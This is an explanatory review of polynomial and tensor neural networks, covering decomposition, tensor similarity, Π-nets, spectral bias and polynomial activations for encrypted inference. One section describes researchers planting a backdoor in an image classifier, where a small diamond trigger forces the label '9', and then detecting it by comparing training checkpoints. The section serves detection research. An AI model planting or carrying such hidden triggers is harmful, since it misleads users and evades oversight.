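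Deleting about 70% of the hidden dimensions did not lower the accuracy, and deleting about 90% lowered it slightly. The constant input dominates the first two layers, so their effective dimensions are small. Without it, the effective dimension was about 14 in every layer, which the researchers think reflects the dataset.

Because the first two layers were almost linear, the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels. The leading eigenvectors looked like typical digits. The leading negative eigenvectors for 5 responded to a stroke closing the top of the digit, which would make it look like a 9. In one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect raised the score for 9, but many smaller negative effects lowered it enough for 3 to score slightly higher.

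This way of tracing features depends on the near-linearity, and the researchers expect deeper models to have interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

ODT also has an error bound. The coefficients of the whole network change by at most a fraction ε if the directions deleted at each point hold no more than ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the squared norm, where L is the number of layers. With three layers and an ε of 10%, that limit is 0.07%. The bound doesn't cover the loss or the accuracy, so the evidence for the claim that 70% of the dimensions are unnecessary comes from testing the truncated model.

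The algorithm builds each layer's full tensor, so memory limits how far it scales. Each tensor has 17 million numbers at width 256 and 69 billion at width 4,096, a common width for language models.

### What the χ-net costs in accuracy

Dooms and colleagues write in their abstract that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy compared to their baseline counterparts". Their own measurements on the house numbers show a gap at every depth:

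| Hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The three-layer χ-net was less accurate than a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and a χ-net needed four layers to match a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the result as near parity, which is fairer. Longer training improved the ReLU networks but did not always improve the χ-nets.

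The comparison is between networks of equal depth, which may favour the χ-net, because at the same width each of its layers has two weight matrices where a ReLU layer has one. The χ-net's second and third layers added only 1.6 points, which fits the finding that two of its three layers were close to linear. ODT's main success has therefore been on a network that gained little from its depth.

### Tensor similarity

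An inner product that takes little compute also makes it possible to compare two networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of the networks' coefficient arrays, a measure they call tensor similarity. Comparing the weights entry by entry does not work well, because reordering the hidden units changes the matrices but not the function. Comparing outputs on test data misses any behaviour that the data does not trigger.

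They choose the inner product so that it has a meaning in terms of outputs. It equals the average product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. For two quadratics xᵀQx and xᵀPx, this average is

2·tr(QP) + tr(Q)·tr(P)

where Q and P are interaction matrices and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. No sampling is necessary. For x₁² and x₂² the formula gives 1, and for either function with itself it gives 3, so their similarity is ⅓. They use different inputs, but neither is ever negative, so their outputs agree to some extent. The similarity of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ is 0.

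The researchers prove that tensor similarity equals 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. A score of 1 therefore guarantees that the two functions differ at most by a positive scale factor, even on untested inputs.

In practice, the guarantee is weaker for deep networks. The full guarantee requires averaging over every reordering of the array's input indices, which would mean building the whole array. The researchers say in an appendix that this is intractable, so they reorder each layer's inputs separately. A score of 1 still means that the functions match, but matching functions don't always score 1.

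Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another does the same with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0 because the first-layer values of one network have inner products of zero with those of the other. This underestimate should be smaller for successive checkpoints of one training run, whose layers are likely to split the computation in similar ways.

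### A backdoor, and a small language model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues inserted one into a house-number classifier with a single bilinear layer. They stamped a small black diamond in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

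The researchers compared checkpoints from before and after the change. Their summary figure, Δ, is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods:

| Measure | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for "9" only | 0.43 |
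| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the trigger gave the clearest signal, but using them requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity did best among the measures that don't require this, and its results indicated the right class.

It did so using clean checkpoints from the same training run. Someone who receives a single suspicious model has no such checkpoints to compare it with. A large change in one class is also not evidence of an attack, because the measure detects a change in the function but does not identify the cause. In another experiment, the researchers added the digit 9 to the training data, removed it and added it again, and the similarity for that class split just as clearly.

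Random normal inputs make the measure sensitive to hidden triggers, because they give a corner of the image as much weight as the middle. They also give weight to inputs that never occur. The researchers examined this with small models that had to find the second-highest of four numbers, drawn from nine different distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' actual outputs. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. The models almost never needed the weights that would select that number, but those weights still counted towards tensor similarity.

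The largest test used a language model with two bilinear attention layers and no feed-forward layers. It had 2.9 million parameters, fewer than 800,000 of them in the attention layers. The researchers trained it on about 4 billion tokens and compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The phases are plausible because the model's memory for common word sequences also kept changing through most of training. But the true phases are unknown, so this test is weaker than the backdoor test. The model is also too small to provide much evidence about scaling.

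### Whether exact algebra gives understanding

Riggs gives several reasons to expect tensor networks to be easier to interpret. Their layers combine into a single object, so structure that spans the network becomes visible. Their weights describe the computation for all inputs, not only those in a dataset. They are also scale-invariant, meaning that a stronger signal along a direction affects the same later components in the same proportions.

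Biases and residual connections break the scale invariance. χ-nets have a constant input, which acts as a bias, and transformers have residual connections, so doubling a signal in either kind of network can change which terms matter most.

The other advantages are real, but they have not yet made these networks easy to interpret. Riggs, one of the approach's main advocates, wrote after the paper on tensor similarity appeared that reverse-engineering even toy algorithmic tasks in these networks was still very hard. Riggs also could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Riggs sees these difficulties as a reason to continue, arguing that researchers who cannot explain a task in the easier kind of network are missing a concept, and that such a network is the best place to look for it.

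Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, explain why an exact description might not be enough. They want an explanation to be faithful to the network's internal steps, to consist of parts that combine into the whole, and to be short. A description of every component can be correct but useless, for example if it calls each one "a mathematical function". By their standard, a complete list of 5 × 10¹⁴ coefficients is perfectly faithful but much too long. They propose searching for ways to restructure a network that shorten its description without changing what it computes, as ODT does before it truncates anything.

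Whether a short description exists depends on what the network has learned. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suspect that there often isn't one, and that any account simpler than the network's own arithmetic will leave out a lot. In biology, proteins are useful units because the parts of one protein interact far more with each other than with the rest of the cell, but Shlegeris doubts that the values inside a neural network form such clusters. The house-number classifier is a small counterexample, since its first two layers had very few important interactions once ODT had rewritten them, but no one has shown the same for a language model.

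Riggs argues that tensor networks could be useful even if they are too expensive for the most capable general models. People could train small ones for a single task that needs high reliability, such as driving, and pay more for a system whose behaviour they can check. Someone would still have to interpret a useful model first.

### Models that are not bilinear

A more practical objection is that the language models people use have activation functions, so these methods do not apply to them. Tarasov and colleagues point out that stacking a SwiGLU layer's three weight matrices into a single array does not help. The model never computes with that array, so decomposing it does not decompose the layer's function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that the restriction excludes most leading models, but argue that multilinear networks would still be useful for testing interpretability methods,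 even if they never matched the performance of standard networks.

*TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire standard transformer, including the activation functions and normalisation, as one linear operator built from high-order tensors, without changing the model. But the operator's entries depend on the input, so each operator describes what the model did with only one text. Comparing two such operators cannot establish that two models agree on every input.

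*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* offers a different compromise by leaving the model unchanged and using quadratic functions to analyse its hidden vectors. A bilinear autoencoder describes the table of all products xᵢxⱼ of a hidden vector x as a sum of a few patterns, each with a strength xᵀWx for some matrix W, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds x itself from a few directions. For vectors of length 1,024, the table has about a million entries, but training never has to build it, because the inner product of the tables for x and y is (x·y)².

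In Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model with 0.8 billion parameters, one pattern arranged uses of the word "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another had positive values for "for example" and "for instance" and negative values for other uses of "for".

The researchers compared three versions:

- Atomic patterns each measure one squared projection, (w·x)².
- Composite patterns combine a few squared projections from a shared list.
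- Quadratic patterns have no such restriction.

Across the tested layers, the quadratic version reconstructed the products best and the atomic version worst. But in the layer examined most closely, the quadratic patterns were the hardest to interpret because each involved many dimensions, while five dimensions captured most of the composite ones.

The patterns also varied between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse patterns. Individual patterns agreed by just 15% to 50%, although the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The method therefore seems to find a stable region of the model's hidden space but not a unique way to divide it into concepts.

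This answers only part of the objection. The exact algebra applies to the autoencoder, but the SwiGLU layers that produce and use the hidden vectors are as hard to interpret as before. The researchers also left it to future work to remove a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes, so it is not yet known whether Qwen relies on the patterns they found.

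## Π-nets: building a high-degree polynomial from shared factors

A stack of bilinear layers reaches a high degree by feeding quadratics into quadratics. The designer of a Π-net instead starts with one polynomial of a chosen degree and looks for a compact way to store its coefficients. Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) proposed several ways to do this in *Π-nets* and tested them on images, speech and 3D shapes.

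### The full expansion

For an input x with d numbers, one output of a general polynomial of degree 3 is

y = β + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ

For each output, the linear coefficients form a vector, the quadratic ones a matrix and the cubic ones a three-way array. In a polynomial of degree N, the highest-degree coefficients form an N-way array with dᴺ entries.

Such arrays soon become too large to store, as the earlier counts for 768 inputs showed. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the cubic array for a single class score has 29 billion entries. CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of this size in ten classes, has only 50,000 training images for fitting those entries.

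### The coupled factorisation

An array is cheap to store if its entries are products, Wᵢⱼₖ = aᵢbⱼcₖ. The cubic term then separates:

Σᵢⱼₖ aᵢbⱼcₖxᵢxⱼxₖ = (a·x)(b·x)(c·x)

Three vectors replace the array, so it never has to be built. A sum of k arrays, each defined by three vectors, is called a CP decomposition. It can represent any array if k is large enough, but a small k restricts the polynomial. The bilinear layer D(Lx ⊙ Rx) uses the same method for quadratics.

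Factoring each degree separately takes one projection of x for the linear term, two for the quadratic and three for the cubic. Chrysos and colleagues share projections between degrees. In their coupled factorisation, U₁, U₂ and U₃ are matrices with k rows and d columns, C is an output matrix, and the terms are

- linear: C(U₁x)
- quadratic: C(U₂x ⊙ U₁x + U₃x ⊙ U₁x)
- cubic: C(U₃x ⊙ U₂x ⊙ U₁x)

The pattern looks arbitrary, but a short recursion produces exactly these terms:

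h₁ = U₁x
hₙ = (Uₙx) ⊙ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁
y = Ch_N + β

The second step gives h₂ = U₂x ⊙ U₁x + U₁x. The third multiplies h₂ by U₃x, which produces a cubic term and a second quadratic term, and adds h₂ back. Each step raises the degree by one because it multiplies the running result by a new projection of the original input, and the skip connection keeps the lower-degree terms. Each step adds only one matrix, so the number of weights grows in proportion to N. With k = 512, a cubic in 3,072 inputs with ten outputs needs about 4.7 million weights instead of 290 billion.

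The recursion also factorises. With N = 3, each entry of the final h is

(u₁·x)(1 + u₂·x)(1 + u₃·x)

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the matching rows of the three matrices. This form shows what the sharing gives up. A single unit cannot produce the quadratic (u₁·x)(u₂·x) without also producing the linear term u₁·x. A second unit can cancel the linear term, so the restriction costs extra width but does not rule out any polynomial.

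### A degree-3 example

Take two inputs, two units and one output, with β = 0 and these weights:

- U₁ has rows (1, 2) and (1, −1)
- U₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- U₃ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1)
- C is (1, −2)

For x = (2, 1), the three projections are (4, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The recursion gives

h₁ = (4, 1)
h₂ = (2·4 + 4, 1·1 + 1) = (12, 2)
h₃ = (1·12 + 12, 3·2 + 2) = (24, 8)

and the output is 24 − 2·8 = 8. Multiplying out the brackets for any x gives

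y = −x₁ + 4x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ + 6x₂² − x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂² + 2x₂³

which is also 8 at (2, 1). The network has 14 weights, while a cubic in two inputs has only nine coefficients apart from the constant. The factorisation saves nothing at this size, because its advantage comes from replacing d³ with a multiple of d.

### The nested factorisation

In the coupled version, each unit keeps its own running product and never exchanges information with the others until the end. The nested version mixes them at every step:

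hₙ = (Aₙx) ⊙ (Sₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ), starting from h₁ = (A₁x) ⊙ b₁

Here Sₙ is a square matrix and bₙ is a learned vector. The degree still rises by one per step, and the polynomial keeps lower-degree terms because bₙ adds a new linear term, (Aₙx) ⊙ bₙ, at each step. Without the factor Aₙx, the formula is an ordinary linear layer, so a designer can convert an existing network by multiplying each layer's output by a projection of the input. A third version adds hₙ₋₁ as a skip connection, which suits networks that already have residual connections.

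Chrysos and colleagues point out that StyleGAN, a generator of face images, has roughly the nested form. It transforms random numbers and multiplies every layer by a projection of the result. They attribute StyleGAN's improvement over its predecessor to the polynomial's rising degree, whereas its developers explained the improvement in terms of artistic style. Chrysos and colleagues did not test their explanation separately, and StyleGAN's layers also contain normalisation.

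### Products of polynomials

The output of one expansion can serve as the input to another. Chrysos and colleagues call this a product of polynomials, although the polynomials are composed and it is their degrees that multiply. Eight steps or layers give very different degrees:

| Design | Degree |
|---|---|
| One expansion with eight projections of the input | 8 |
| Eight stacked bilinear layers | 256 |
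| Eight stacked expansions of degree 3 | 6,561 |

A single expansion would need 256 projections to match the degree of eight bilinear layers. With fewer projections, it has a lower degree and is much less sensitive to the size of the input.

At degree 2, the coupled expansion is C[(U₁x) ⊙ (1 + U₂x)] + β, which is a bilinear layer with biases. A product of degree-2 expansions is therefore a stack of bilinear layers. Chrysos and colleagues preferred products of polynomials because they reach a given degree with far fewer weights, so their classifiers were closer to stacked bilinear layers than to a single high-degree expansion.

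### The headline results kept activation functions

Most of the early results that attracted attention came from adding products to networks that still had activation functions. Chrysos and colleagues modified SNGAN, a standard image generator, in this way and trained it on CIFAR-10. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The average distance over ten runs fell from 19.06 to 17.65 with a single polynomial and to 16.79 with a product of polynomials. In StyleGAN, making one component polynomial improved the best score on faces from 7.15 to 6.82.

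For classification they converted ResNets, convolutional networks with residual connections. Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, a longer account of the same work, report that the converted networks needed fewer blocks, and so fewer parameters, for the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard network | Π-net with activations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5%, 11.2 million parameters | 94.5%, 6.0 million |
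| CIFAR-100 | 76.9%, 21.3 million | 76.9%, 14.7 million |
| Speech Commands | 95.1%, 21.3 million | 95.1%, 13.2 million |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and Speech Commands has one-second recordings of 35 words.

On ImageNet, the first paper reports a rise in accuracy from 76.4% to 77.1% for a 50-layer ResNet. It describes the increase in model size as extremely small, but by its own figures the model was 37% larger and about 12% slower, so some of the gain may come from size. The model also passed the quadratic terms through tanh to stabilise training, so even the added terms were not polynomial. In face recognition, where the model was only 4% larger, the share of people correctly identified among a million distractors rose from 98.28% to 98.78%.

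### The first tests without activation functions

Chrysos and colleagues also trained generators whose only activation function was a tanh at the output. These generators produced recognisable clothes and faces, but the evidence is sample images without quality scores. The network that judged the images during training kept its standard design.

Chrysos and colleagues built their activation-free classifiers by adding a product to each block of a ResNet. Ignoring activation functions, a standard block computes x + Cx, while theirs computed x + Cx + (Cx) ⊙ x. They describe the accuracy as close to that of the original network. In later measurements, the activation-free Π-net scored 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 66.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.5% and 75.6% for an 18-layer ResNet with activations. The nine-point gap on CIFAR-100 is considerable, but the ResNet scored only 39.1% and 16.8% when its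 activations were removed and no products were added.

Raising the degree of each block from 2 to as much as 5 made the classifiers worse. Chrysos and colleagues suspected overfitting, since eight blocks of degree 3 already produce a polynomial of degree 6,561. The block design may also have contributed, because each extra factor was x itself, not a new projection. The higher degree therefore added more extreme terms without new weights to control them.

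The best early result without activation functions came from 3D shapes. The task was to compress a mesh, a surface made of connected points, and then rebuild it. The standard network had an average error of 0.635 mm. The Π-net's error was 0.476 mm with activation functions and 0.474 mm without them, so removing them did not increase the error. The full Π-net used an additional convolution in each layer. A simpler version reused the existing convolution and had an error of 0.529 mm without activation functions, which was still lower than the standard network's. This version adds the square of each number to the number itself, so it is a network with a polynomial activation function. Both versions normalised the quadratic terms separately for each mesh, so neither was fully polynomial, even without activation functions.

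### PDC: separate factors for every degree

*Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks* (Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) classifies existing image networks by their polynomial degree, ignoring activation functions. A ResNet block is then x + Cx + b, which has degree 1. A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image, uses the averages to compute a scaling factor for each channel, and multiplies the channel by that factor, which gives degree 2. A non-local block, which works like attention, has degree 3 if its softmax is also ignored. These degrees describe the networks' multiplications, not the full functions they compute, since activation functions make a real ResNet nonlinear.

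The classification suggested a new block, PDC, that stops sharing factors between degrees. A degree-3 block computes

y = β + C₁x + (C₂x) ⊙ (C₃x) + (C₄x) ⊙ (C₅x) ⊙ (C₆x)

Each term now has its own weights, so the block can learn a quadratic term without also learning a linear one. The number of matrices grows with the degree N as N(N + 1)/2, and the researchers thought degrees above four might be impractical.

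With activation functions, PDC matched the Π-net's 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 using 4.3 million parameters instead of 6.1 million. On ImageNet, PDC reached 71.0% with 10.7 million parameters, against 69.8% for an 18-layer ResNet with 11.7 million. PDC's accuracy advantage was larger with little training data. With 50 training images per class on CIFAR-10, PDC scored 42.6%, the Π-net 39.7% and the ResNet 34.7%.

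Chrysos and colleagues then removed the activation functions. The degrees in the table are for one block:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with activations | 11.2 | 94.5% | 75.6% |
| ResNet without | 11.2 | 39.1% | 16.8% |
| Π-net without, degree 2 | 11.9 | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Π-net without, degree 3 | 11.2 | 89.1% | 64.8% |
| Π-net without, degree 4 | 11.2 | 87.7% | 62.6% |
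| PDC without, degree 2 | about 5.4 | 90.9% | 68.9% |
| PDC without, degree 3 | 11.2 | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| PDC without, degree 4 | 18.8 | 91.8% | 69.9% |

The degree-3 PDC has the same number of parameters as the ResNet with activations, but its accuracy was 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it made about 50% more errors. The gap was much smaller on Speech Commands, where PDC scored 97.2% without activations and the ResNet scored 97.7% with them. The researchers concluded that simple datasets may not always need activation functions.

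Unlike the Π-net, PDC improved when its blocks went from degree 2 to degree 3. But its parameter count also doubled, so the comparison does not show whether the higher degree or the larger size caused the improvement. Later image models, including regularised polynomial networks, MONet and PolyNeXt, were designed to close the remaining gap to standard networks.

### Learning high frequencies sooner

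Ordinary networks learn smooth, slowly varying patterns before fine detail. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) described this as a bias towards low frequencies. The bias may help networks ignore noise, but it is a disadvantage when the detail matters. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) describes it as a significant difficulty for networks that solve differential equations whose solutions span a wide range of frequencies.

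Products could weaken this bias, because multiplying two waves creates a faster one. For example, a wave with 5 cycles times a wave with 7 gives a sum of waves with 2 and 12 cycles. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Choraria, Dadi and colleagues, 2022) studies this with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how training on one example changes the output on another. Each eigenvalue of this table sets how fast the network learns one pattern. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by about 1 − λ at each step, so reducing it to 1% of its initial value takes about 44 steps if λ is 0.1 and 4,600 if λ is 0.001.

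They compared a very wide two-layer ReLU network with one that multiplies two ReLU projections together, using inputs spread evenly over a sphere of dimension d. For the ordinary network, the eigenvalue for patterns of frequency k falls roughly as 1/k^(d+1). Under their theorem, the product network's eigenvalue falls no faster than about 1/k^(d/2+2), which would make high frequencies much quicker to learn.

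That rate cannot be correct when d is 4 or more. The number of independent patterns of frequency k grows like k^(d−1), and the eigenvalues of all the patterns must add up to the table's diagonal entry, which is 1.5 for this network, but at the stated rate their sum would be infinite. The theorem therefore does not establish the speed-up, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

In one experiment, six-layer networks had to learn a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles. The Π-net learned the fast waves sooner than the ordinary network. The difference remained when the ordinary network had nine layers and more parameters than the Π-net, and when it had additive skip connections. In a second experiment, networks had to reproduce a noisy photograph. At their best, both kinds of network matched the clean original about equally well, but the Π-net reached that point in roughly half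 as many steps. It then also began to copy the noise sooner.

The same tendency is a disadvantage when the labels are wrong. Choraria and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and added rapidly varying errors to the labels. An ordinary network learned the true labels first and the errors later, but adding one multiplicative layer made it fit the errors much earlier.

In the sine-wave and photograph experiments, both networks used the same learning rate, so some of the difference could come from products making each training step effectively larger, which would speed up learning at every frequency. The results also concern products added to ReLUs more than products replacing them, and the theoretical analysis keeps the ReLUs too.

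### What remained unsolved in 2025

Training stability was a problem from the start. In 2020, Chrysos and colleagues warned that high-degree terms can produce unbounded gradients and that activation-free classifiers seemed prone to overfitting, and they called for better normalisation methods. In their 2025 survey of elementwise products, Chrysos and colleagues still note that designers often put activation functions between the terms of a polynomial to stabilise training.

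The survey also identifies gaps in the theory. One concerns how much a small change in the input can alter the output. For a nested expansion of degree N without biases and with inputs between −1 and 1, the output changes by at most

N · ‖C‖ · ‖A₁‖‖S₁‖ · … · ‖A_N‖‖S_N‖

times the largest change in any input. Here ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix. The factor N appears because the input enters the product N times. If C has norm 1 and the other matrices have norm 2, the bound is 1,024 at degree 4 and 524,288 at degree 8. It assumes the worst case at every step, so the true sensitivity could be far lower.

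A similar bound limits how well such networks can fit random labels, which is one way to estimate how much they might overfit. Both bounds suggest keeping the matrix norms small during training. Chrysos and colleagues ask whether tighter bounds are possible, whether they would lead to better regularisation, and whether similar bounds hold for other networks with elementwise products. They also call for extending the spectral-bias analysis to inputs that, like real images, are not spread evenly over a sphere.

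## Replacing ReLU with a polynomial activation function

Another way to build a polynomial network is to keep a standard architecture and replace each activation function with a polynomial in one variable, such as x² + x. The network still has an elementwise activation function, but it can be fully polynomial. Poggio and colleagues used these networks to study overfitting because polynomial approximations of ReLU preserved the behaviour they wanted to explain. Most of the research comes from cryptography, where the aim is to imitate ReLU with as little computation as possible.

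### Why encrypted computation needs polynomials

Homomorphic encryption lets a company's model classify a hospital's scan without the company seeing it, because only the hospital can decrypt the scan and the answer. The usual schemes can only add and multiply, so the model can't use comparisons or division. The number of multiplications is also limited, as Hesamifard, Takabi and Ghasemi (2017) explain in *CryptoDL*. Encryption adds a little noise to each number, and every operation increases it, multiplication most of all. Too much noise makes the result impossible to decrypt. A procedure called bootstrapping reduces the noise but is slow.

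The computation a polynomial needs therefore depends largely on how many multiplications must be done in sequence. Three squarings in a row give x⁸, and a polynomial of degree d needs at least log₂ d successive multiplications. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, also needs comparisons, so encrypted image networks usually take averages or sums instead.

Secure multi-party computation favours polynomials for a different reason. Two parties split each number x into random-looking shares, x = x_A + x_B, and each holds one. They can add numbers without communicating, but a multiplication takes one exchange of messages. In the software that Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues (2023) used for *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions*, a ReLU took nine. They evaluated a whole polynomial in one exchange by expanding each power.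 For example,

x³ = x_A³ + 3x_A²x_B + 3x_Ax_B² + x_B³

Each party computes the powers of its own share, and the parties then do all the multiplications at once. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, polynomials reduced the number of exchanges from 552 to 160. With the computers in Ohio and Frankfurt, the fastest polynomial version classified an image in 105 seconds, compared with 269 seconds for a system that computed ReLU exactly.

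Some encrypted computation doesn't need polynomials. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) uses TFHE, an encryption scheme that can look up a function's value in a table. Most work on large models uses CKKS, which processes thousands of numbers at once but has no such lookup.

### Fitting a quadratic to ReLU

The simplest replacement is x², which takes one multiplication. A closer imitation comes from choosing the coefficients that minimise the average squared difference from ReLU over an interval. On [−1, 1], the best quadratic is

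p(x) = 3/32 + x/2 + 15x²/32

Its largest error inside the interval is 3/32, or about 0.09, at x = 0, where ReLU has its corner. Outside the interval the error grows quickly:

| x | ReLU(x) | p(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 41.97 | 41.97 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 51.97 | 41.97 |

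A minimax fit minimises the largest error instead of the average. *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks* (Ali, So and Avestimehr, 2020) gives the minimax quadratic on [−a, a] as x²/(2a) + x/2 + a/16. Its largest error is a/16, which grows in proportion to the interval's width. Raising the degree reduces the error only slowly, because ReLU has a corner at zero. Doubling the interval's width or halving the permitted error roughly doubles the degree needed.

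Ali and colleagues needed integer coefficients because some cryptographic methods work only with integers. No polynomial with integer coefficients can approximate ReLU closely on [−1, 1], because the values of such a polynomial at 1 and −1 always differ by an even number, whereas ReLU's differ by 1. Doubling ReLU makes that difference 2, which removes the obstacle, and leads to x² + x, which equals 2·ReLU(x) at −1, 0 and 1.

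They compared this function with plain squaring in two convolutional networks, one with seven activation layers and one with nine:

| Activation layers | Dataset | ReLU | x² + x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 77.4% |
| 7 | CIFAR-100 | 54.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| 9 | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| 9 | CIFAR-100 | 64.2% | 55.4% | 46.0% |

Adding the linear term raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points. The comparison with ReLU doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function, because the polynomial networks also used integer arithmetic, and the seven-layer one used a different kind of pooling.

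Despite these results, the two polynomials let a network compute almost the same functions. Since x² + x = (x + ½)² − ¼, changing the biases before and after a squaring unit can turn one into the other, exactly in a fully connected layer and with small differences at the image borders in a convolution. The gain therefore probably comes from easier training rather than from new functions. Near zero, x² + x passes gradients on because it behaves like x, while x² is almost flat.

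A designer can also learn the polynomial's coefficients during training instead of fitting them to ReLU. In *AutoPoly-HE*, Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026) start each activation as the function x and train its coefficients with the rest of the network. They try degrees 2 to 6 and choose one by weighing accuracy against the amount of encrypted computation required. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method produced 0.23x² + 1.12x − 0.05 and reached 85.9% accuracy. Their formula also clips x to a learned range before applying the polynomial. Clipping requires a comparison, so the function as written is not a polynomial, although they describe it as fully compatible with homomorphic encryption.

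### How values escape from the interval

A small error in one layer can become a large one a few layers later. Suppose each layer passes a single value on unchanged and then applies the quadratic p. ReLU would leave a value of 2 as it is, but over five layers p turns it into 2.97, 5.71, 18.2, 165 and 12,839. Once the value is large, each layer roughly squares it. Even a value of 1, at the edge of the fitted interval, falls outside the interval after one layer, because p(1) is 1.06.

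Diaa and colleagues observed this while training a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a degree-4 polynomial fitted on [−5, 5]. At first, some inputs left the interval without causing much harm. One training step later, a single value in the first layer went too far outside it, and the last activation produced an output of about −2,000. The resulting gradient was so large that the weights soon overflowed. The collapse took about three passes through the training data. Diaa and colleagues credit Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) with identifying the problem, which they call escaping activations.

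Their solution has three main parts:

- A penalty of (x/4.8)¹⁰ discourages large inputs to the activation function. It is about 0.001 at x = 2.4, 1 at x = 4.8 and 1,024 at x = 9.6.
- Clipping cuts off any input that still leaves the interval, but only during training.
- A warm-up increases the strength of the penalty over the first few passes through the data, because early penalties would otherwise be enormous.

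After training they remove the clipping, which leaves the polynomial

0.314 + 0.5x + 0.156x² − 0.00293x⁴

The polynomial gives 4.89 at x = 5, close to ReLU's 5, but −8.4 at x = 10, where ReLU gives 10. The network is fully polynomial when it runs, so its accuracy depends on new images producing values in the same range as the training images did.

Batch normalisation helps by rescaling each layer's values to a standard size. In a small convolutional network trained with the range penalty, it raised accuracy from 83.0% to 87.4% with the polynomial and from 88.8% to 90.1% with ReLU, narrowing the gap from 5.8 points to 2.7. Its constants are fixed after training, so an unusual input can still produce values outside the intended range.

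Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peregrine*, build the rescaling into the activation function. ReLU(x) equals q·ReLU(x/q) for any positive q, so they divide each channel by a q that brings its values into [−3, 3], apply a degree-4 polynomial and multiply by q again. After training, q is a constant, so the whole operation remains a polynomial of degree 4. This approach lets them start from a trained ReLU network and adapt it with brief further training.

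### Encrypted image classification

With these precautions, degree-4 polynomials come within a few points of the original activation functions, even on ImageNet:

| Network | Dataset | Original | Polynomial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 93.4% | Diaa and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 74.9% | Diaa and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.8% | 77.7% | Diaa and colleagues |
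| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 93.6% | Ling and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.8% | 67.8% | Ling and colleagues |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 71.9% | 70.1% | Ling and colleagues |

The ResNet-50 comparison probably overstates how much accuracy the polynomial loses, because the original network came pretrained from a software library, whereas Diaa and colleagues trained the polynomial version themselves. A higher-degree polynomial reached 79.2%, but their cryptographic software lacked the numerical precision to run it.

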